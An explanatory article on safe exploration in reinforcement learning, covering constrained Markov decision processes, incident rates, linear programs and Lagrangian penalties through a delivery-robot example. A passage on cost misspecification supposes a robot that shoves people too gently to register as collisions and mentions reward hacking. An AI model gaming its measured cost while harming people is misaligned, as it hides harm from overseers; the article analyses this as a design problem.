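# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: constrained Markov decision processes and the estimation of failure rates

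## Learning by trial and error, and what counts as an incident

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher rewards later. Researchers have used the method to play Go and to control robots. Some of the actions an agent tries cause harm, as when a robot arm presses too hard or a vehicle hits something. Safe exploration is the study of how to limit that harm while the agent is still learning. Much of the work starts from the constrained Markov decision process, a model in which the agent earns as much reward as it can while keeping the expected frequency of harmful events below a set limit. Enforcing the limit requires estimating that frequency, which is difficult because a careful learner produces few harmful events.

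### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels through an office building. Once a second its controller, the agent, reads the state, which is everything it takes into account at that moment: position, speed, battery charge, and what the sensors show of doors and people. It then chooses an action, here a speed and a steering angle. The reward is a score, for example 10 points for a delivered parcel minus 1 point for every minute on the way. One run from the mail room to the recipient's door is an episode. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, usually with some randomness.

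A Markov decision process puts these pieces together. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that this chance depends only on the present state and action and not on the earlier history. That is why the robot's state has to include its speed: position alone would not tell where the robot will be a second later. The quality of a policy π is then its expected total reward,

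J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. With γ equal to 1, this is the average number of points per delivery if the robot followed π for endlessly many deliveries.

If the designer knew every transition probability, a computer could in principle work out the best policy before the robot moved. A learning agent does not have these probabilities and must learn about them by acting. Suppose the robot has driven down the main corridor fifty times, at about four minutes a trip, but has never taken the route through the kitchen. More trips down the corridor will not show how long the kitchen route takes, or how often someone there steps backwards into the robot's path. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) notes that a learner has to select inputs with unpredictable consequences in order to learn about them.

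Simple algorithms explore crudely. One common method takes the action it estimates to be best on most steps and a random action on a small fraction of them. If that fraction is 5 percent, a four-minute delivery of 240 steps includes about twelve random choices of speed and steering, some perhaps beside a staircase. A policy that has learned a little can also do damage without random choices, because it acts on wrong estimates.

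### Counting incidents

An incident is one occurrence of the event that the designer wants the agent to avoid. For the delivery robot, the designer might count contact with a person or with furniture as an incident. At every step the agent receives a reward and a cost, which is 1 if an incident happened at that step and 0 if not.

Designers choose which events count as incidents, but the sensors limit that choice. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, used this kind of 0-or-1 signal to train a robot arm to plug a USB connector into a slot on a motherboard. On the real arm, the signal came from force thresholds, forbidden regions and failures that people had annotated. In one of their simulated tasks, where an arm carries a nut to a peg, the incidents were dropping the nut, moving it out of reach and jamming it onto the peg at a bad angle, because each would require someone to step in. Each had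 the same cost of 1, which doesn't show how bad the incident was, though Kushwaha and colleagues' framework also allows a cost that measures the amount of damage.

Such a record can be used to calculate the average number of incidents per episode and the share of episodes with at least one incident. If the robot makes 100 deliveries and has six collisions spread over four of them, the average is 0.06 and the share is 0.04. As the number of episodes under one policy grows, the average approaches the policy's expected incident frequency, and the share approaches its failure rate. The expected incident frequency and the failure rate are equal when every episode ends at its first incident.

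Deducting points for each collision would be simpler, because the agent would maximise a single score, but it is hard to know in advance how many points to deduct. Suppose the delivery robot's kitchen route saves two minutes, worth 2 points, and leads to a collision on one trip in forty. With a penalty of p points per collision, the route gains 2 points and loses p/40 on average, so an agent that maximises reward will take it whenever p is below 80. Nobody can calculate that threshold in advance, because estimating the collision rate takes many trips through the kitchen. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei make the general argument that too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour and too severe a one may prevent the agent from learning anything. They add that even a well-chosen fixed penalty shapes the policy at the end of training and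 does nothing to meet a safety requirement that applies throughout training.

### A safe result and a safe way of getting there

After a training run, one can ask whether the final policy is safe, whether every policy the agent used during learning was safe, and how many incidents happened in total. The answers can differ, since a robot may crash repeatedly while learning an excellent policy, or finish training without hitting anything and still have a policy that would soon have hit someone if it had kept running.

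Definitions in the literature do not always separate safety during learning from safety in deployment. García and Fernández, in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, include problems in which safety constraints matter during "the learning and/or deployment processes", so a method with no safety constraints during learning can still qualify. Kushwaha and colleagues require constraints to hold in both periods. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, distinguish safe exploration most clearly from safe reinforcement learning in general by requiring every intermediate policy to be safe, not only the last one. Safe exploration therefore concerns the policies used during learning and the incidents they cause.

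The USB connector experiment illustrates how much a final score can leave out. Shithil and Liu trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions on the real arm. They tested the final policy on 50 attempts and counted unsafe events throughout training.

| Method | Success rate of the final policy | Incidents per three-hour session |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, no safety mechanism | 0.71 | 56 |
| SAC-C, penalties for incidents | 0.70 | 37 |
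| SEVI, switches to a recovery policy when risk or uncertainty looks high | 0.83 | 15 |

SERL and SAC-C ended with nearly the same success rate, but one caused half again as many incidents as the other. SERL's figure works out to roughly one incident every three minutes. SEVI's total of 15 depends on when counting began, because it covers only the online session. Its risk estimator learned from recorded failures, and Shithil and Liu used 50 failed runs to help set its thresholds before that session started.

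An incident count for the whole of training can also hide unsafe policies. Suppose there are 30 collisions in 10,000 training deliveries, an average of 3 in 1,000, and the designer tolerates one in 200. If the collisions are spread evenly, the designer has little to object to. If all 30 fall in the first 100 deliveries, the average is the same, but the early policies collided on about three trips in ten, sixty times the rate the designer tolerates. Ray and colleagues call this average over all of training the cost rate. They recommend it as one of three measures for Safety Gym, their set of simulated test tasks, along with the task performance and constraint satisfaction of the final policy. They want the measure to cover everything the agent did, not only separate test runs. The cost rate is a good measure of total harm, but it cannot show whether the agent passed through a dangerous stretch.

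A single incident also does not settle whether a policy was safe, because safety in this sense depends on how often the policy causes incidents in the long run. Under the same tolerance of one collision in 200 deliveries, a policy that collides once in 1,000 is well within the limit, yet it has a 63 percent chance of at least one collision over 1,000 deliveries. A policy that collides once in 50 deliveries does so at four times the tolerated rate, but if the agent uses it for only ten deliveries before the next update, there is an 82 percent chance of no collisions.

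### Other things that "safe" has meant

Many researchers define safety by labels rather than frequencies. They mark certain states as unsafe, and the agent counts as safe if it never enters them. *Guardian* (2025) instead labels each pair of state and action with a fixed rule g(s, a), which equals 1 if the action is permissible in that state and 0 if not. A valid policy gives zero probability to any action marked 0. This works well where an expert can write the labels. For example, experienced pilots can give ranges of pitch, roll and speed within which a model helicopter would still land safely if its control shut down.

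Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, conclude that safety is a property of policies, and that labelling states, or actions in states, as safe or unsafe can be inadequate. They construct a small example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one pass through the same state and take the same action there, so neither label would be correct. How often the agent visits a state also matters. A wet ramp on which the delivery robot slips once in a hundred crossings may be acceptable for a single trip, but a policy that crosses it a hundred times has a 63 percent chance of at least one slip.

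Moldovan and Abbeel base their own definition of safety on the agent's ability to return. An environment is ergodic if the agent can reach any state from any other by some policy, so that every mistake can eventually be undone. Most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, but most physical systems are not ergodic. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot take off again by itself. Moldovan and Abbeel call a policy δ-safe if, when someone recalls the agent at a random time, a return policy exists that brings it home with probability at least δ. This probability reflects both chance and the agent's uncertainty about the environment, and the same return policy must be used whichever possible environment is the real one. If a robot knows that one of two doors leads back and the other leads to a flight of stairs, but not which is which, the trip is unsafe even though a way home exists.

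Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel avoid this problem by constraining a lower bound on the probability of return, which may make exploration slower than necessary. In a simple demonstration from an earlier paper with the same title, they put an agent on a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The agent could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it could see only the squares next to it. With a standard exploration algorithm, which favours unfamiliar squares, the agent got stuck on low ground. With the safety constraint, it first made sure it had a way back and went on to reveal the map.

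Requiring reversibility rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. Ray and colleagues raise this objection and refer to *Safe Exploration Techniques for Reinforcement Learning* (Pecka and Svoboda, 2014) for the discussion, but they grant that the rule is useful in some practical robotics problems. The objection applies to the delivery robot because its whole job is to hand over the parcel, and it cannot restore the earlier state once the recipient has taken it. A designer could leave the parcel out of the description of the home state, but that means deciding which irreversible changes matter, which is close to drawing up a list of incidents. The rule can also allow harm. A robot that bruises a passer-by and then drives home has satisfied it, unless the state includes the bruise.

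Another proposal counts an agent as safer if its reward varies less from one episode to the next. Ray and colleagues reject this and other criteria based only on reward, because they don't separate how well the agent does its task from how much harm it does. Long waits at the lift make the delivery robot's reward vary a great deal without hurting anyone, and its reward can be the same on every trip even if it clips the same chair each time.

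### Why not learn in a simulator?

A collision in a simulator does no damage, and most of the successes of reinforcement learning have come from simulators. Yang and colleagues accept that safe exploration is unnecessary when the agent can learn from a faithful simulator or a very large set of recorded data. Such simulators are rare for robots and vehicles, because the physics is complicated and data on the particular task are scarce. Learning in simulation first and then adjusting on the real machine helps, but the agent still meets conditions outside those it knows to be safe.

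An agent that maximises reward will tend to exploit a simulator's errors when they increase its reward, so these errors do more than add noise. For example, in early experiments in *The Open Ant* (2026), which introduces a walking robot for research, one behaviour earned a high reward in simulation but the physical robot could not reproduce it. Training on the physical robot avoids this problem, but it again raises the question of what random actions do to the machine.

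Real robots learn slowly, wear out, and need someone to reset the scene after each attempt. *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that large-scale random exploration in the physical world is generally impractical. Kushwaha and colleagues note that exceeding a robot's torque limit even once can cause irreversible damage. A human supervisor can take over when an incident seems likely, but *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) points out that fatigue, slow reactions and cost then limit how long and at what scale the robot can train. Even research on avoiding incidents is often done only in simulation. *SafeExplorer* (2026), a method for reducing falls during training, has so far prevented only simulated falls, and the paper leaves the move to hardware for future work.

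People are even harder to simulate than machines, and an incident involving them can be far worse than a broken gripper. Ray and colleagues' examples include a car that injures someone, a system that gives false answers about medical emergencies, and a recommender that shows users psychologically harmful material. In medicine, an agent might choose drug doses and learn their effects by trying them on real patients.

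Yang and colleagues require that no incident happen at all. They acknowledge that an agent with no prior knowledge of its environment can learn which actions are dangerous only by taking some of them, which makes incidents inevitable. Their method therefore needs prior knowledge, in the form of a model that gives, for every state and action, a set of possible next states that is certain to contain the true one. Moldovan and Abbeel's earlier paper sets a less strict standard. Its example is a robot helicopter practising an aerobatic manoeuvre. Repairs are expensive, but no one can rule out every accident, so they accept a low probability of a crash.

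## The constrained Markov decision process

A designer who accepts a low probability of harm, as Moldovan and Abbeel did for their helicopter, still has to say how low. The constrained Markov decision process makes that number part of the problem. It keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of the ordinary model, and adds a cost c(s, a) for each state and action and a limit d. The problem is then to

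maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost, computed in the same way with costs in place of rewards. Policies that keep to the limit are feasible. Using any other policy is a constraint violation, even if no incident happens to follow.

Researchers usually credit the model to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, and Ray and colleagues call it the de facto standard in constrained reinforcement learning. Their version allows several costs, each with its own limit, so a designer could set one limit for contact with furniture and a far lower one for contact with people. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes the model's popularity to the cost having the same mathematical structure as the reward. Methods that predict or improve future reward therefore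 work for future cost with little change.

### What the limit bounds

With a cost of 1 per incident, the total cost of an episode is N, the number of incidents in it, and J_c(π) is the expected incident frequency. Because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations,

J_c(π) = P(incident at step 0) + P(incident at step 1) + …

This holds even if one incident makes the next more likely, for example when the robot bounces off a chair into a table.

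The same number also limits the probability of any incident at all. Markov's inequality states that P(N ≥ k) ≤ E[N]/k for any quantity N that is never negative and any positive k. With k equal to 1, it gives

P(at least one incident) ≤ J_c(π).

N is at least 1 in every episode with an incident and 0 in the rest, so its average cannot be lower than the share of episodes with an incident. With d = 0.005, at most one delivery in 200 includes a collision, and at most one in 1,000 includes five or more. Wachi and colleagues explain that limits on the failure rate are hard to handle directly, and that some researchers use this inequality to replace them with a limit on the expected count.

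Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, make the failure rate equal to J_c(π) by charging a cost of 1 when the agent enters the unsafe part of the environment and never letting it leave. In other cases the bound can be loose. Suppose a policy gets the robot wedged in a doorway on 0.2 percent of its deliveries, and each time it hits the frame ten times before someone frees it. The expected incident frequency is 0.02, four times the limit, although only one delivery in 500 has any collision. The constraint would then reject a policy that is acceptable to a designer who cares only about the share of deliveries with a collision. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in general, a suitable limit on total cost is sufficient for a limit on the probability of harm but not equivalent to it.

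### Episodes, discounting and long-run averages

There are three common ways to add up the cost.

| Version | J_c(π) | Unit of d when each incident costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Per episode of H steps | E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{H−1}] | incidents per episode |
| Discounted | E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] | incidents, with later ones counting for less |
| Long-run average | limit of E[c₀ + … + c_{T−1}]/T as T grows | incidents per step |

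The per-episode version fits tasks with a clear end. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2021) uses episodes of equal length. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018), an episode runs until the agent reaches a terminal state, such as the recipient's door.

Discounting is mathematically convenient, but it makes d harder to interpret. With γ = 0.99, a collision in the last second of a four-minute delivery counts about 0.09 times as much as one in the first second. If all of a policy's collisions happen at the recipient's door, it could cause one in every twenty deliveries and still meet a discounted limit of 0.005. The problem shrinks as γ approaches 1. If the designer tolerates a probability δ of harm over T steps, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows that discounting lets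 the true probability exceed δ by an amount of order δT(1 − γ), and gives a tighter limit that removes the excess but makes the policy more cautious.

The discount can also describe how long the task lasts. Suppose the episode stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, whatever the robot does. It is still running at step t with probability γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted cost of this randomly shortened episode equals the discounted cost of the endless one. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) relies on this equivalence. With γ = 0.99, the average episode lasts 100 steps, less than half a delivery. For tasks that end at the first incident, Wagener and colleagues similarly interpret the discounted cost as a weighted average of the probabilities of failing within one step, two steps and so on, with the most weight on the short horizons.

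The long-run average suits systems that make decisions often and run indefinitely. Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy (2024), in *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, mention the control of queues in computer systems. For a robot that spends 240 steps on a delivery, a limit of 0.005 collisions per delivery becomes one collision per 48,000 steps, or about 13 hours of driving. Harm that occurs only during a finite period at the start does not affect the average. A policy that makes the robot scrape the mail-room door on its first departure and never again has a long-run average of zero.

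### Solving a known model with a linear program

Suppose for now that the designer knows every transition probability. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a computer can find the best action state by state, working backwards from the end of the episode. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues point out that this recursion no longer characterises the best policy once there is a limit on total cost. The right action in one state then depends on the risks the policy takes in all the others. For example, whether the robot may cut a corner by the kitchen depends on how often it has to pass the crowded lift.

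The standard solution is to search over occupancy measures instead of policies. An occupancy measure μ(s, a) is the fraction of all steps at which the agent is in state s and takes action a. For the long-run average, and with a reward to maximise, the program that Provodin and colleagues describe is

maximise Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

- Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d
- Σₐ μ(s′, a) = Σ μ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′
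- μ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a, and Σ μ(s, a) = 1

where a sum without a subscript runs over all states and actions. The equation for each state s′ is a balance: the robot must leave the lift lobby as often as it enters. Without it, the program could put all the weight on the moment of handing over a parcel, which earns the points, and none on the driving that leads there. To turn the solution back into a policy, one divides:

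π(a | s) = μ(s, a) / Σₐ′ μ(s, a′).

If the robot spends 3 percent of its steps in the lobby and turns left there on 2 percent of all steps, its policy in the lobby is to turn left with probability two thirds.

Reward and cost are linear in μ, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Reward and cost are not generally linear in the policy's action probabilities, though. Suppose, for example, that the robot earns a point only if it turns left at two junctions in a row, and it reaches the second junction only by turning left at the first. Always turning left earns 1, and always turning right earns 0. Turning left with probability one half at each junction earns 0.25, which is less than the average of 0.5. Averaging the two policies' occupancy measures instead gives a policy that earns 0.5. It turns left half the time at the first junction and always at the second, because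 only the always-left policy reaches the second junction.

Occupancy measures also explain why the agent doesn't need to remember its history. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a tutorial blog post, takes any policy, even one that depends on memory, and applies the division above to its occupancy measure. This gives a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same reward and cost.

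The linear program has one variable for each pair of state and action. For a robot with 10,000 states and 20 actions, it has 200,000 variables, which is manageable. A robot that works from camera images and continuous positions has no finite list of such pairs. Chow and colleagues give this problem and the need for a known model as main reasons why constrained models had not become popular in reinforcement learning.

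### Two routes

In an example small enough to solve by hand, the delivery robot has two routes to a recipient. The fast route earns 10 points and has a 0.02 probability of a collision. The slow route earns 6 points and has a 0.001 probability of a collision. No delivery has more than one collision, and the limit is d = 0.005, or one collision in 200 deliveries.

Let q be the probability that the robot takes the fast route. Then

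J_r = 10q + 6(1 − q) = 6 + 4q

J_c = 0.02q + 0.001(1 − q) = 0.001 + 0.019q.

The limit requires 0.001 + 0.019q ≤ 0.005, so q can be at most 0.004/0.019 = 4/19, or about 21 percent. The reward rises with q, so the best policy sets q to this maximum and earns 6 + 16/19, or about 6.84 points per delivery. In 1,000 deliveries, the robot takes the fast route about 210 times and the slow route about 790 times, with an average of 4.2 collisions on the fast route and 0.8 on the slow one.

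Always taking the fast route would exceed the limit fourfold, while always taking the slow route would use only a fifth of the allowance and give up 0.84 points per delivery. The best policy therefore has to randomise, which is never necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and a linear program always has a solution at a corner. Without the limit, the corners correspond to policies that never randomise. The limit cuts through the solid and creates new corners on the edges between two old ones, and these correspond to mixtures of two policies. More limits can require more mixing, but *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) shows that the number of limits restricts how much randomisation is needed. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* gives a linear program that computes a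 mixture of non-random policies directly. With such a mixture, the robot would toss a weighted coin in the mail room and then follow one policy for the whole trip.

Randomisation can be hard to justify to the people it affects. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises problems of accountability, reproducibility and explanation, and someone hit by the robot on the fast route might well object that a coin toss sent it there. But forbidding randomisation loses 0.84 points per delivery in this example, and in other cases the loss can be as large as the difference between the best policy and the worst. The blog post also proves that deciding whether any non-random policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, a difficulty that the linear program avoids by allowing randomisation.

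The right amount of randomisation depends on where episodes start. Suppose half the robot's deliveries go to the room next door, with no risk of collision. The limit applies to the average over all deliveries, so the other half may now have a collision probability of 0.01. The robot can therefore take the fast route on 47 percent of those trips, even though that route is no safer than before.

### Putting a price on incidents

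Instead of imposing the limit directly, one can charge the agent for incidents. The charge is the multiplier λ, which is never negative, and the agent's score becomes the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

Imagine an opponent who chooses λ to make this score as low as possible once the policy is known. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can raise λ and push the score down without end. If the policy keeps to the limit, raising λ only helps the agent, so the opponent sets it to zero and the score is J_r(π). Choosing the policy with the best score against this opponent is therefore the original problem:

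max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ).

The problem becomes easier if the opponent chooses λ first and the agent responds. For a fixed λ, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc, which standard algorithms can solve, leaving only the search for the λ that makes the agent's best score lowest. In many optimisation problems, this reversed version gives only an upper bound on the true answer. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the bound is exact here, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the limit. The usual theorems for convex problems do not apply directly, because averaging two policies' action probabilities can give less than the average of their rewards, as in the two-junction example. The proof uses occupancy measures instead. The average of two occupancy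 measures is always the occupancy measure of some policy, so each further equal relaxation of the limit adds at most as much reward as the one before, which is the property the theorem requires.

For the two routes, the Lagrangian is

L(q, λ) = 6 + 0.004λ + (4 − 0.019λ)q.

The agent's best response depends only on the sign of 4 − 0.019λ.

| Price per collision (λ) | Best response | Collisions per delivery | Best score |
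|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always fast | 0.02 | 10.00 |
| 100 | always fast | 0.02 | 8.50 |
| 200 | always fast | 0.02 | 7.00 |
| about 210.5 | any mixture | 0.001 to 0.02 | 6.84 |
| 250 | always slow | 0.001 | 7.00 |
| 400 | always slow | 0.001 | 7.60 |

The best score is lowest at λ = 4/0.019, or about 210.5, where it equals 6.84, the same value as before. This λ is the fast route's extra reward divided by its extra collisions. It is also the rate at which the best reward rises when the limit d increases slightly, so raising d from 0.005 to 0.006 would add 210.5 × 0.001, or about 0.21 points per delivery.

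In this example, knowing the right fixed penalty in advance would still not be enough to produce the right policy. Any penalty below 210.5 makes the robot always take the fast route, and any penalty above it makes the robot always take the slow one. At exactly 210.5 every mixture has the same score, so an algorithm that breaks the tie arbitrarily may settle on the fast route every time. The mixture q = 4/19 differs from the others because its J_c equals d, so the opponent gains nothing by changing the penalty. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against someone who chooses each move with equal probability, every strategy has the same expected result, but only the equally random strategy leaves the other player nothing to exploit.

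Such ties also occur in problems with more than one state. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe a task in which an agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise stay at the base as much as possible. The best policy chooses between the available moves with equal probability, but no choice of weights leads the agent to this behaviour. If the agent earns less in each region than at the base, it spends half its time at the base, the most that the rules of movement allow. If it earns the most in one region, it stays there permanently. If it earns the same in all three places, every policy is equally good. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such cases to be widespread, because an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that does not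 randomise, while a constrained one often has none. Lagrangian learning algorithms adjust λ during training instead of fixing it, but the tie remains at the value they are looking for.

Slater's condition requires that some policy stay strictly below the limit. The slow route does so by 0.004. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) uses this margin to restrict the search for λ. At the best multiplier, no policy's score can exceed the best feasible reward, and the slow route's score is its own reward plus λ times 0.004. If total reward per delivery lies between 0 and 10, λ can therefore be at most 10/0.004 = 2,500. This bound is far above 210.5, but it gives an algorithm a finite range to search.

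For a finite model, the reversed problem gives the right value even without Slater's condition, because duality for linear programs does not depend on it, as *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) notes. However, the range of correct multipliers then has no upper limit. If the slow route's collision probability were exactly 0.005, the robot would have to take that route every time, and every multiplier from about 267 upwards would give the correct value of 6. If the probability were 0.006, no policy would be feasible, and the search would increase λ without limit.

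### What the model takes for granted

Both solution methods use the collision probabilities 0.02 and 0.001 as inputs, but these probabilities are unknown for a new robot. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the framework defines which policies are feasible and which is best, but does not by itself describe how to explore while satisfying the constraints.

The designer can estimate the collision probabilities first, but errors in the estimates can produce a solution that violates the collision limit or leave the linear program with no solution. Suppose the designer sends the robot along each route 100 times and uses the observed collision rates in the program. There is a 13 percent chance that no collisions occur on the fast route. The program's solution is then to take that route every time, which causes collisions at four times the permitted frequency. If one collision occurs on the fast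 route and none on the slow route, the solution is to take the fast route on half of all deliveries, which causes collisions at about twice the permitted frequency. There is also an 8 percent chance that at least one collision occurs on each route. Both estimates are then 0.01 or higher, and the program has no solution, although the true problem has one.

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues address the possible lack of a feasible policy by searching over all models statistically compatible with the data, a set that very likely includes the true one. Provodin and colleagues draw one plausible model at random and, if it has no feasible policy, send the agent to the state it has visited least. The policy it follows to get there minimises travel time and ignores incidents, so the agent may explore with the least caution when it has little information about the risks.

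The test drives also violate the constraint. In 100 trips on the fast route, the robot has two collisions on average, which is four times the permitted frequency. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues accept such violations as part of learning and try to keep the number of samples small. If the robot instead took the fast route on only the permitted 21 percent of deliveries from the start, it would need about 475 deliveries to collect 100 fast trips. But calculating that percentage requires the collision probabilities that those trips are meant to measure.

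## Whether a limit on expected frequency is the right requirement

Ray and colleagues propose constraints as the standard formulation for safe exploration, although an incident limit, unlike a fixed penalty, requires an estimate of how often the policy causes incidents. They object that nobody can choose the right fixed penalty in advance and that it does not keep the agent safe while it learns. They also argue that designers can specify safety separately from the task and that a learned prohibition may carry over to new tasks. A reader can accept these arguments and still doubt that the expected number of incidents is the right quantity to constrain.

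### Specifying safety separately from the task

Ray and colleagues start from safety engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from circumstances that lead to harm. They add that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, below which reducing the constrained quantity further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The limit d marks that point, and a weighted sum of objectives has no standard way to mark it.

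Collisions with people do not fit this description well. Going from one collision in 200 deliveries to one in 400 prevents injuries, but an agent that already meets the constraint gets no credit for it. In the two-route example, the best policy uses up the whole allowance, and it would do so even if the fast route earned only a hundredth of a point more than the slow one. A penalty lowers the reward for every collision, and a designer can combine it with a limit.

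Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, defend constraints for deep learning, but they grant that a penalty may suit a preference with no clear threshold. For non-negotiable requirements, they argue that a stated limit makes designers accountable. Anyone can see that the limit d has changed from 0.005 to 0.01, whereas lowering a penalty from 250 points to 200 looks like routine tuning, even though it multiplies the collision rate by twenty in the two-route example.

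A harder objection is that the cost function may be wrong. Alignment is the problem of making an agent behave as its users intend, and mistakes in the reward are a common source of failure. Ray and colleagues report the criticism that mistakes in the cost function can be just as harmful, so that constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around". Suppose the delivery robot's sensor registers a contact only above a certain force. A policy that slowly pushes people out of the way then has an expected incident frequency of zero and satisfies any limit. Tightening the limit could even encourage such behaviour, because each recorded collision would then mean a greater loss of reward, while unrecorded ones would still carry no penalty. Conversely, if brushing against a curtain counts as a collision, the robot may give up a safe route to avoid it.

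Safety Gym shows how narrow a cost function can be. Its easier navigation tasks include a vase but assign no cost to hitting it, so an agent could knock it over in every episode and still meet the limit. The omission was deliberate in this test task, but in a real building it would more likely be an oversight.

Ray and colleagues reply, correctly, that methods for learning a reward from human judgements can also learn a cost function, but a learned cost function can still miss harms that nobody included in the examples. A better argument for their position is that a penalty needs the same cost function, so misspecification is no reason to prefer a penalty. Keeping cost and reward separate also lets a designer test the cost function on known incidents without considering the task. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that this separation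 prevents reward hacking, in which an agent achieves a high reward through harmful behaviour. The separation can do that only for harms that the cost function records.

### Whether the right penalty would do as well

Ramirez and colleagues show how laborious the search for a penalty can be. In one example, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs. In another, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. None of the 20 penalties tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of that target. A Lagrangian method, which adjusts the multiplier during training, reached it with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well find a working penalty. Neither example involves reinforcement learning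 on a real machine, where each extra training run could also cause incidents.

A defender of penalties can answer that the only difficulty is finding the right multiplier. With that multiplier, the best penalised score equals the best reward under the constraint. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* adds that a problem with n limits always has a best policy that randomises in at most n states. With one limit, some non-random policy that is best under the right penalty therefore agrees with a constrained optimum in every state but one. That state may hardly matter in a task with thousands of small decisions, but in the two-route example it is the mail room, where the choice determines the whole route.

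This near-equivalence also assumes that the agent can choose among all policies. A neural network of a given size can represent only some of them, and a penalty may then miss the constrained solution altogether. Ramirez and colleagues give a simple mathematical example of such a failure: minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. With a penalty c, the quantity to minimise becomes cos x + c sin x, which is lowest at an end of the interval:

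- if c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, which violates the limit
- if c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, which satisfies the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x
- if c equals 1, both ends are minima.

No value of c gives the solution in between. The simplest Lagrangian updates do not converge on this problem either, and Ramirez and colleagues had to damp changes in the multiplier to get convergence.

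### Safety during learning, and on the next task

Unlike a fixed penalty, a constraint in principle rules out unsafe policies during training, but algorithms don't always satisfy it. Ray and colleagues tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at every update to keep each policy within the limit. Averaged over 18 tasks, the amount by which CPO's final policies exceeded the limit was still 59 percent of the excess for an unconstrained algorithm. Two Lagrangian algorithms reduced this to 2 or 3 percent, but they earned only about a quarter and a third of the unconstrained algorithm's reward.

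Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, found almost the reverse. They tested trained policies on three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a later collection of similar simulations, with a limit of 25 on the average cost of a 1,000-step episode. Eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task exceeded the limit, with average costs from 47 to 87. The exception was CPO on the easiest task, which had an average cost of 19 but earned only about a ninth of the reward of the best algorithm there. Tetteh and Fleming removed the policies' randomness for these tests, which can change the average cost, so the excess may not be entirely due to training. Both sets of results still show that setting a limit does not ensure that a standard algorithm meets it.

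Ray and colleagues conjecture that safety requirements transfer between tasks more easily than rewards do. For example, a reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies to both. The definition of an incident probably does transfer more easily than a reward, but the frequency of incidents need not stay the same. A policy that collides on one delivery in 200 in a quiet office may do far worse in a hospital corridor, and a predictor of collisions trained in the office may fail to detect the new dangers. Ray and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent stays within its limit when the task changes, because learning the new task could make it forget what it had learned about safety.

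### Incidents that come in bursts

Suppose one policy causes a single incident in every hundredth episode, and another causes 100 incidents in one episode out of 10,000 and none in the rest. Both have an expected frequency of 0.01 incidents per episode. *SteinGate* (2026) objects to limits on expected cost because a policy can offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs. *SHAPO* (2026) extends this concern to the policies an agent uses while exploring.

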